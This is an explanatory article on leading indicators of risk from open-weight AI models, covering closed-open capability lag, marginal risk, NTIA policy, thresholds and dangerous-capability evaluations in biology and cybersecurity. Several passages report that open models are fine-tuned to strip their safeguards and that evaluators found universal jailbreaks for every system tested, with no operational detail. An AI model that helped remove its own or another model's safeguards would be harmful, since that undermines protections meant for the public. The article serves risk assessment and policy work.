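# Leading indicators of risk from future open-weight AI models

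## Why open-weight releases need early warning

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights, and anyone else who uses the model does so through a service the developer controls. A leading indicator of risk from open-weight models is a measurement of something that open models cannot do yet but are likely to do later. Evaluators usually take this measurement from a closed model, because closed models have so far reached new capabilities first. They look for signs of danger this early because nobody can recall weights once they are public.

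### Weights and access to them

A large language model's weights are the billions of numbers that together determine which output it produces for a given input. The developer sets their values through training, which means running the model on a vast number of examples and adjusting the weights along the way. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Once the model is trained, copying the file of weights costs next to nothing.

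Access to a model can range from fully closed to fully open. A developer may keep a model for internal use, offer it only through a chat application, or let other programs send it requests through a programming interface (API). Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model (train it a little further on their own data) while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A model becomes open-weight when its weights are available for download. "Open source" is a stricter term that normally also requires the training code and data and a permissive licence. Most models called open source, including Meta's Llama models, do not meet these requirements.

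In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy, described what changes when a developer releases a model's weights. Outsiders can adapt the model to purposes the developer never planned, for far less than the cost of training a new one. They can also run it on their own hardware without sending any data back to the developer, which can no longer see or control what users do.

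Much of the value of open models comes from these same facts. A hospital or a bank can use one without passing confidential records to a third party. Speakers of languages too small to interest a large company can fine-tune a model for themselves, and academics can study systems they could not afford to train. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that a provider cannot alter or discontinue an open model that a product depends on. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, is impossible without the weights.

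Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) summarises a congressional report which found that US models can cost up to 30 times as much per token (a short piece of text) as Chinese ones through an API. In August 2026, 60% of the American requests passing through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That figure excludes models that companies run on their own machines. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on top of Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, argues that competition among hosts pushes prices toward the cost of computing, because any firm with servers can host an open model. A mistaken warning that delayed or blocked a harmless release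 would therefore do harm by keeping a cheaper model from the people who would use it.

### Why a release is irreversible

A company that finds criminals using its closed model can watch the traffic, ban accounts, add filters, fix the weakness they exploited, or withdraw the model. AISI points out that publishing the weights gives up these options permanently. Download sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misuse. Removal does little to stop a determined person, who needs only one surviving copy. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls distribution. Takedown requests probably work better against very large models, whose users tend to need commercial data centres, than against models that fit on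 a personal computer. A developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can remove that training. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, reported that the Chinese company's open-weight model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking. CAISI treated this result as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because its refusal tests covered only prompting, not changes to the weights. Users also find prompts that get around the safeguards of closed models, but the developers of those models can respond when this happens.

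### Leading, coincident and trailing indicators

Indicators of risk from open-weight models can be sorted by their timing, as economists sort statistics. Building permits tend to move before the wider economy, industrial production moves with it, and the average length of unemployment moves after it.

A dangerous capability in a closed model is a leading indicator of risk from future open models. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing, in two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The best open model it had tested by July still performed like closed models from before the jump. A test of an open model at about the time of its release is a coincident indicator. For example, CAISI dated its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after Z.ai published the weights. Recorded harm is a lagging indicator. Bengio and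 colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies which indicate that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations. Lagging evidence is the hardest to dispute but the least useful for deciding about a release. A leading indicator is available before that decision, but using it requires inferring that open models will acquire the capability and that somebody will then use it to do harm.

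To know how early the warning is, an evaluator has to measure how far open models trail closed ones. The *lag* is the time between the first closed-weight model to reach a capability and the first open-weight model to match it. For example, on AISI's tests of individual hacking skills, GLM-5.2 in June 2026 matched closed models from February, a lag of four months. The *capability gap* is the difference in score between the best closed and best open model on a given date. On ExploitBench, which asks models to build attacks on known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, CAISI gave Mythos Preview 57.2% and GLM-5.2 21.4%, a gap of about 36 percentage points. If scores rise steadily, the gap is roughly the lag multiplied by the rate of progress, so if closed and open models both improve twice as fast and the lag stays the same, the gap doubles.

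*Warning time* is what decision-makers actually get: the period from the moment they learn of a capability in a closed model to the moment equivalent weights can be downloaded. It follows that

warning time = lag − reporting delay,

where the reporting delay runs from the closed model's release to the day the news reaches them. If the lag is four months and testing, review and publication take three, one month remains. An evaluator with access before the closed model's release can make the delay negative, and the warning then exceeds the lag. Delays of months do happen. A former State Department official, writing in Just Security in August 2026, recalled that CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, after which the results sat inside the Commerce Department for months. R1 was already open, so there was no warning left to lose in that case, but the same delay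 with a closed model could use up most of the lag.

*Marginal risk* is the risk an open release adds beyond what closed models, existing open models and other tools already make possible. NTIA turned this into three conditions: the risk must be greater with open weights than with closed ones; it must exceed what search engines, other technologies and lesser AI models already allow; and, when the question is whether to restrict a release, it must exceed the risk from weights that are already public. This guards against blaming a new model for information that anyone could find in a library. But Bengio and colleagues describe a weakness in the concept: each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so small increments accumulate. For example, if ten hypothetical releases each raised the expected harm by 5% over the level before them, together they would raise it by 63%, though no single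 release would look alarming. NTIA also warned against treating the concept as permission to publish an unsafe model merely because equally unsafe ones exist.

### The NTIA report and the "policymaking runway"

The use of closed models as an early warning entered US policy through a public consultation. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of powerful AI models with widely available weights. On 26 February 2024, the department's NTIA published its questions in the Federal Register as *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). NTIA asked whether anyone could estimate the time between the deployment of a closed model and that of an open model of similar performance, and which variables would change it. It also asked whether there was any way to regain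 control of weights that had already spread.

NTIA received 332 comments on open-weight models. In one, Withers (2024) of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested that rising costs and growing secrecy might lengthen the lag between closed models and comparable open ones. NTIA concluded in its July 2024 report that reversing a release of model weights was not feasible.

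That report's argument starts with timing. Most research on open models used models that had already been released. It could establish a baseline but could not measure what the next release would add, so evidence that might justify restricting a model could easily appear only after the model's release. Parameter count was a poor substitute for this evidence. The executive order had defined the models of concern partly by their tens of billions of parameters, yet Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperformed the older Llama 2 with 70 billion on a number of benchmarks.

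NTIA considered whether to restrict weights, monitor the field, or accept or promote openness. It decided against restrictions for now because they would hinder research and evidence gathering and might drive investment and talent abroad, while developers in other countries could still release weights. Leaving the field alone would limit the government's ability to understand or reduce new risks. NTIA chose monitoring, though it acknowledged that this would require considerable public spending and disclosure duties that would burden small companies most. It wrote that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

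The monitoring was to proceed in three steps.

1. *Collect evidence.* The government would encourage, and where appropriate compel, audits of models, including closed ones. It would support research and keep a portfolio of risk cases, each with indicators, thresholds and possible responses. (An appendix works through a sample matrix for one weapons scenario.)
2. *Evaluate it.* Officials would compare the indicators with their thresholds and track the lag, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway".
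3. *Act on it.* Where marginal risks substantially outweighed marginal benefits, the government would consider restricting access to models or taking other measures, such as controls on physical materials.

NTIA defined leading indicators broadly, as signs of the risks, benefits and capabilities that open models do not yet have but will. It gave the abilities of closed models as one example. It also wanted to compare the pace of open and closed development on complex tasks, which would show when an open model was about to catch up. The indicators for a risk case could also be social, such as how widely people had adopted a system or how easily they could buy the materials for a weapon. NTIA measured the runway from the moment a closed model achieves a capability, so officials who hear about it late have somewhat less time than the metaphor suggests.

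### After the change of administration

NTIA had admitted that the government lacked the capacity to do much of this. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. That July, the White House published its *2025 AI Action Plan*, which included a section on encouraging open-weight AI. According to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*, NTIA's role was to bring interested parties together so that more small and medium-sized businesses would adopt open models. The plan also directed CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, to examine Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points.

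CAISI did part of this monitoring anyway. It compared Chinese open models with earlier American closed ones and estimated how far behind the Chinese models were, which is close to NTIA's second step. In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart evaluated a Moonshot model in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model launched on 16 July, and its weights were due by 27 July.

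White House policy on testing was less steady. On 5 August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that a voluntary scheme for reviewing advanced models would leave out open ones. News broke eight days later that the administration was preparing to include them after all (PYMNTS, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File*, 2026). The White House finalised the scheme that month but had not published it when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

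By November CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and no permanent head. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that it had stopped publishing its research and that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what AISI, the British institute, receives. Both public bodies had published estimates of the lag, as had private groups such as the research organisation Epoch AI.

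### The assumption behind the method

All of this work assumes that closed models reach new capabilities first and that open models follow after a delay that can be estimated. AISI has tracked cyber capabilities since 2023, and the most capable models on its tests have consistently been closed, which supports the first assumption. But that assumption may not hold in every field. Biological design tools, which work with proteins or DNA instead of ordinary text, can be far smaller than a leading language model, so a laboratory with modest resources could conceivably train and publish one with no earlier closed model to serve as a warning.

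It is hard to predict when open models will match closed ones. Estimates of the general lag in 2026 ranged from about four months, in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, for Epoch AI), to the eight months that CAISI found for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The lag also changes over time, sometimes in ways that informed people don't expect. Withers had seen reasons for it to grow, but by December 2025 AISI was reporting that it had shrunk over the previous two years. Even a steady lag in the past doesn't guarantee that open developers will reproduce an unusually large advance on schedule. AISI declined to infer from GLM-5.2's results that future open models would match the jump it had seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

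## Writing down the risk, its indicators and its thresholds

A test score from a closed model works as a warning only if someone has already decided which harm it relates to and what score is too high. NTIA proposed risk cases, with indicators, thresholds and responses, that would record these decisions in advance.

### From a harm to a threshold

A risk case starts from a harm and works back to something measurable. Suppose an agency is worried about ransomware attacks on hospitals, in which criminals lock a hospital's computers and demand payment. The agency has to specify who would carry out the attacks, because what stops an amateur would not stop an intelligence service. A small criminal group, for example, may be able to run existing hacking tools but not find its way through an unfamiliar network. The agency would then watch for an AI agent that can do this without expert help. Evaluators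 could measure this capability on a cyber range, a simulated network for testing attacks. The agency might decide to act once a model completes the attack in half of its attempts, at a cost the group could afford.

A model can improve a lot without affecting this case. If the group already knows how to trick employees into revealing their passwords, a model that writes better phishing emails doesn't remove an obstacle. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "bottleneck capabilities" for capabilities that most directly determine whether a harm can happen.

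### A sample grid for one weapon

The appendix to the NTIA report works through a scenario in which AI models let more people build a weapon, and in smaller teams. This raises the chance that a malicious person inside the United States builds and uses one. The scenario does not name the weapon, and it excludes trained scientists who use AI to invent more powerful weapons.

It has two indicators, each with four levels. One is how much specialised education a person needs to build the weapon with the model's help. The other is where that person can get the materials. Together the indicators form a grid, and each cell lists the responses available to the responsible agency.

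| Source of materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Specialty supplier, light regulation | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

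The numbers stand for these options:

- 0: do nothing.
- 1: restrict open weights and access to closed models, for specific classes of model.
- 2: restrict access to specific materials.
- 3: put security controls on the fine-tuning of closed models with certain kinds of data, such as biological or chemical data.

To find the right cell, subject-matter experts would probe the leading open and closed models for harmful uses. They would judge how much a model helps, what equipment the work requires, and whether the model can suggest a method with materials that are easier to buy. Suppose they find that someone with a specialised master's degree could build the weapon from materials that a specialty supplier sells without legal restrictions. The grid then gives options 1 and 2, so the agency should consider restricting either a class of models or the materials. It may still decide to recommend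 neither.

If the next model can guide someone with only a bachelor's degree, the case moves one column to the left and option 3 also becomes available. A change in the law moves the case down instead. Light regulation, such as a rule that suppliers must track purchases, doesn't change the options in the master's degree column. Heavy regulation, such as licences for buyers and sellers, changes the entry to 0, but only until a model can help someone with a bachelor's degree. The only entry is then option 1. In this sample, strict control of materials delays the risk, but the models still need to be monitored.

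NTIA offered the grid as an illustration and left real thresholds to specialists. Even so, its omissions would matter in any real risk case. The expected harm from a weapon of this kind is roughly

people able to build it × share who try × share who succeed × harm per success.

The grid deals only with the first of these terms, and only loosely. If ten times as many people hold the relevant bachelor's degree as the master's, moving one column multiplies that term by about ten, but in the row for unrestricted suppliers it only adds an option. A weapon that could kill one person and a weapon that could kill thousands would fall in the same cell. The scenario mentions smaller teams, but neither indicator measures team size. The grid also omits the models' benefits, although NTIA says elsewhere that officials should take them into account. It contains no date either. If the evidence comes from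 a closed model, officials also need an estimate of the lag between closed and open models to know when option 1 would come too late for open ones.

### Technical and societal indicators

Education in this grid is a technical indicator because it depends on what a model can do for its user. The supply of materials is mainly a societal indicator, though a model can change it by finding a substitute for a controlled ingredient. Other technical indicators include scores on difficult tasks and an AI agent's ability to act outside the chat window. Evaluators can measure these early, on closed models, but a high score does not show that anyone will cause harm.

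Societal indicators are closer to the harm itself, but some become available late. For example, nobody can count an open model's users before its release. The supply of materials is an exception, because officials can check it at any time and can often change it. NTIA expected that the most effective way to reduce risk would often be to target something other than the model's weights. Tse and colleagues give the example of companies that make DNA to order and check each order for dangerous sequences. If such checks work, a model with the same biological ability poses less risk, and its threshold could be higher.

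### Why size and computing power make poor thresholds

Regulators have often preferred numbers they can know without testing a model. Executive Order 14110 used parameter count, but Llama 3 had already shown this to be a poor guide by the time NTIA reported in July 2024. Some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of parameters, far below the order's tens of billions, and a personal computer is enough to make a deepfake video.

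Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually given in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The argument for a compute threshold is that more compute generally produces a more capable model, and developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends compute as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. It calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk, because some models trained with a lot of it are harmless and some trained with little are dangerous. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so the level of risk at a fixed threshold changes over time.

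A threshold of this kind can catch too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold within months, and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it.

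A training-compute threshold can also miss important models. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, reports that he also said a 10²⁶ threshold had left an incident involving the hosting site Hugging Face outside the rules. Anthropic had supported that threshold as a starting point for California's AI law, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ FLOP.

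OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested another measure in November: pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A lower loss means better prediction. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902). But GPT-4.5 also scored lower (137 against 149) on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. A rule blocking models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model by that index.

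Measuring capability avoids this problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models that took different tests on one scale without assuming anything about how capability grows with compute. This general score still cannot replace the specific indicators in a risk case, because two models with equal scores may perform differently on questions about viruses or computer networks.

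### Describing the attacker

A specific test also has to assume how much skill and what resources the model's user has. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) surveyed the safety policies of 12 developers as of April 2026 and found that they rarely state these assumptions. The coding company Magic was an exception. It based one of the thresholds for its own models on an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power. Other policies referred to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms, and those of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly not published comparable policies.

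Zhang proposes that before developers design the test, they describe the attacker under six headings: skill with AI, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Each heading has four or five tiers, and past cases help set the boundaries between them. Zhang cites a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. At the other extreme, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million in 2026 dollars making the nerve agent sarin.

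Two worked profiles show why the details matter. One is a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone in a university laboratory, has less than $1,000 and is willing to spend several months. Because this person already knows the science, Zhang suggests testing whether a model helps with planning, using participants with real expertise. The other is a criminal group of five with up to $1 million, a one-week time horizon and little knowledge of its target. For this group, the test should measure whether the model speeds up research on the target and makes particular attack methods easier. A developer who called both "moderately capable" might run the same test for each and learn little about either.

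The tiers are not yet easy to apply consistently. Zhang places the graduate in the second tier of AI skill, for people who run their own models, but describes someone with minimal experience beyond consumer chat services, which fits the first tier. This difference matters for an open-weight release because a person in the first tier would need somebody else to host a modified model.

### The case for a lower threshold for open models

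In November 2026, the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, published the framework by Tse and colleagues. Its central claim about thresholds is that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of "as-released" capability than a closed one. As-released capability is what a model can do in the form its developer publishes.

The developer of a closed model can judge its risk with its filters, monitoring and trained refusals in place. Once a model's weights are public, its risk should be judged by how much a well-resourced attacker could get out of it through further training. Few people have the skill to do this well, but a single team that does can publish the altered model for everyone else to download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers and users have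 already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack becomes practical once the attacker can get a model to perform at 60 points on some test. If safeguards reduce the performance an attacker can get from a closed model by 15 points, that model becomes dangerous at an underlying score of 75. If someone removes an open model's safeguards and further training adds 5 points, that model becomes dangerous at an underlying score of 55. The 20-point difference is the 15 points the safeguards take away plus the 5 points the training adds.

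Tse and colleagues give no such numbers, and instead ask developers to consider four things together: the setting in which people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the first three outweigh society's resilience. The list is sensible, but the framework leaves the weighing to "holistic judgment", so two developers could disagree about whether to release the same model. The threshold could rise if open models help defenders more than attackers.

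### The marginal-risk objection

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, object to judging an open model by its abilities alone. Their example is a language model that gives accurate information about pandemic pathogens, which is less alarming because the same information is on the internet. They ask anyone who claims that open models increase a risk to name the threat, describe the existing risk and the existing defences, show what open models add, consider how defences could adapt, and state the remaining uncertainties. They applied these six steps to seven earlier studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six of the seven.

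Their method does not always favour release. They judged the added risk from open models to be low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person and run them on a phone or laptop.

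Zhang's proposal fits this objection well. A claim about added risk needs a baseline, which depends on what a given attacker could already do without the model. Two developers who assume different attackers are therefore using different baselines. A profile does not complete the analysis, though, because it contains nothing about defences.

The lower threshold is easier to challenge. In the example above, 15 of the 20 points came from the closed model's safeguards, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that these work. If attackers can easily get around them, the gap shrinks towards the 5 points that further training adds. It may disappear if another open model with the same abilities is already available. The lower threshold is therefore justified to the extent that closed safeguards work and no equivalent open model exists, and evaluators can test both conditions.

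Tse and colleagues accept the idea of marginal risk, but how they apply it partly undermines their argument. They recommend the heaviest scrutiny for open models that exceed the closed frontier and only light measures for those well below it. Yet an open model well below the frontier can still be the first to offer a dangerous capability without enforceable safeguards, and this is more likely when closed models improve quickly. A better comparison is with what attackers can obtain, which excludes unreleased closed models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI compared its open gpt-oss models with existing open and closed models, and gave added harm more weight than in earlier releases because it could do so little after publication.

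The baseline moves as new models are released, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can compound. To catch this, an evaluator can also compare each release with the models available on a fixed earlier date. Old conclusions also need rechecking as models improve. The low estimate for automated flaw-finding assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. That assumption needs fresh evidence because AISI measured a jump in cyber capability in April 2026.

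### False alarms and missed alarms

Every threshold produces some mix of false alarms, which lead officials to restrict models that would have done little harm, and missed alarms, which let dangerous models through. Lowering the threshold reduces missed alarms but increases false ones.

How low it should be depends on what the errors cost. Suppose that restricting a release costs *F* in lost benefits, that the harm would cost *H*, and that the restriction would prevent a share *e* of it. If *p* is the probability that the release would lead to the harm, restriction is worthwhile on average when

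*p* > *F* / (*e* × *H*).

If the harm would be 20 times as bad as the restriction and the restriction would prevent all of it, officials should act at any probability above 5%. If developers abroad are likely to publish similar weights anyway, so that the restriction would prevent only half the harm, the threshold rises to 10%. Nobody can fill in these values precisely for a future model, but the formula shows that people who agree about a model's abilities may still want different thresholds because they disagree about *F* or *e*.

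The harm from a false alarm is easy to underestimate because it consists largely of missed benefits. Kapoor and colleagues put the computing cost of training the Llama 2 models at about $6 million. If Meta had withheld the weights, most of the researchers and small companies that used them could not have paid for a replacement. In cybersecurity, a false alarm may also deprive defenders of a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their six steps don't provide a way to weigh such losses against the added risk.

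If a false alarm leads a developer to delay a release, the loss is limited to the delay, whereas weights published because of a missed alarm cannot be taken back. This difference favours caution when the possible harm is very large, but it does not justify restricting everything that looks suspicious. NTIA wanted significant evidence before any restriction on weights because of the burden a restriction would impose.

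Officials can avoid some of this conflict by setting more than one threshold. Responses with a small *F* can reasonably begin at a low probability. An agency might warn software companies or repeat a test when a closed model first shows signs of a dangerous capability, and consider restricting weights only at a much higher probability. Tse and colleagues similarly distinguish "yellow lines", which call for stronger precautions, from "red lines", which mark unacceptable outcomes. In their yellow zone, a developer can give vetted researchers access first and decide later whether to release the weights.

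Tests more often miss a dangerous capability than report one that isn't there. The machine-learning professor David Krueger, whom Zhang quotes, told a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. A model may fail a task because the evaluators gave it too little time, too small a budget or the wrong tools. A score just below the threshold is therefore weak evidence of safety, and the score that triggers a closer look should be set some way below the level at which the harm becomes practical.

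## Testing leading closed models for dangerous capabilities

A closed model's score can indicate the risk from future open models only if evaluators tested the model roughly as people would use an open equivalent: without the developer's protections, with good tools and with a realistic budget. Few tests meet all three conditions, and those that most closely resemble a real attack or real laboratory work take the most time and money.

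### Why evaluators switch the safeguards off

Developers of closed models monitor accounts, ban users and run classifiers (separate programs that block suspicious prompts and answers) on their own servers. These safeguards are not part of the model's weights, so an open equivalent would come without them, and its users could remove its trained refusals.

Tests run with safeguards on can make the more capable of two models look safer. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which use tricks to get past a model's refusals, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. But when the security company Irregular ran both models through complete attack scenarios in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra's average success rate was 59% and Sol's was 27%. An open model with Astra's abilities would therefore be more dangerous than one with Sol's, even though Astra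 could be the safer product because it refuses more requests.

Evaluators therefore ask the developer for a version without safeguards. If they cannot get one, they can try to bypass the safeguards themselves. AISI said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it had tested. Finding one took experts ten minutes on one leading system and more than seven hours on another. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. If evaluators run out of time before finding a jailbreak, the score they report will reflect the safeguards as much as the model's capabilities.

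Testers also have to decide how much effort to put into drawing out a model's capabilities. Copies of an open model stay available for years, during which attackers can improve their tools and computing will probably get cheaper. The relevant score for a leading indicator is therefore what a skilled attacker could get from the model next year, which may be well above what an ordinary customer gets on launch day.

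### Question sets

The cheapest tests are sets of questions. AISI has more than 280 open-ended questions in each of biology and chemistry, on topics such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. Specialists, most with doctorates, scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. According to AISI, models first outscored the biology specialists in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best model scored about 60% higher than those specialists.

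A model could do well on such questions by knowing the literature, whereas the Virology Capabilities Test is meant to measure practical know-how that people normally pick up from colleagues. Each question describes an experiment that has gone wrong and asks for the most likely cause. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported that virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. o3 outperformed 94% of the experts, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. By May 2026 the latest models were scoring between 55% and 61% on the test's 322 questions, about as well as teams of leading virologists (Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*).

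AISI also asks models to write complete laboratory protocols. AI graders mark each one out of ten, and a score below five means an essential part is missing. To check the marks, AISI has had some protocols carried out in a laboratory. Models first produced workable protocols in late 2024, but an untrained person may not be able to follow even a correct one.

### Narrow practical tasks

In cybersecurity, evaluators can test a model by having it do the work itself. They usually use "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model must break into a deliberately flawed system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Retrieving the text proves that the attack worked, so no one has to judge the quality of an answer. AISI's narrow cyber tasks cover skills such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). AISI sorts the tasks by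 how much experience a person would need to complete them, and uses 70 of its 96 tasks to compare models over time.

| Level | Person who could typically solve it | Tasks in the comparison set |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little cybersecurity experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

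No model could complete an expert-level cyber task before April 2025. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model succeeded on 73% of its attempts at that level. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon afterwards, and it scored 71.4%, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for the earlier GPT-5.4 (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). The difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview is too small to mean much, but the 19-point improvement over GPT-5.4 is more likely to be meaningful.

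The same tasks yield a *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI's estimate of the horizon's doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

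Some newer tests use real software and hardware instead of the prepared puzzles. On one of these, Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 17% on hard challenges and GPT-6 Astra scored 39%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite", so this test can still measure further progress.

### Cyber ranges and the jump of spring 2026

A real intrusion requires an attacker to combine many such skills without losing track of the plan. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and a standard set of hacking tools. It has to explore the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and finally copy sensitive data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. AISI estimates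 that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

A range can give early warning because evaluators can count the steps a model completes even if it never finishes, and that count can rise before the first full success. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish the range, which it did in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 finished in two of ten attempts, and in three of ten in results AISI published later. By then AISI had received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in six of ten. It was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system.

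The agency in the hospital ransomware example would act once a model succeeded in half of all attempts. The first version of Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, below that threshold, and the second succeeded in six, above it. But with only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six with about 26% to 88%. The agency would therefore have had good reason to start preparing after the first result.

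### The hardened range of December 2026

"The Last Ones" soon became too easy for the leading models. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could nearly complete it on an average run, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Meanwhile, AISI was building harder ranges. The hardest, "Zero Energy", took five months to build, and AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it (Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

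Zero Energy represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its network has separate corporate, management and research areas, a dedicated computer for administrators, encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that blocks known kinds of attack. The designers deliberately left no route into Zero Energy, whereas "The Last Ones" contains a planted chain of weaknesses. The model starts without a password and has to recover a scrambled copy of the password that controls the research area's Windows systems.

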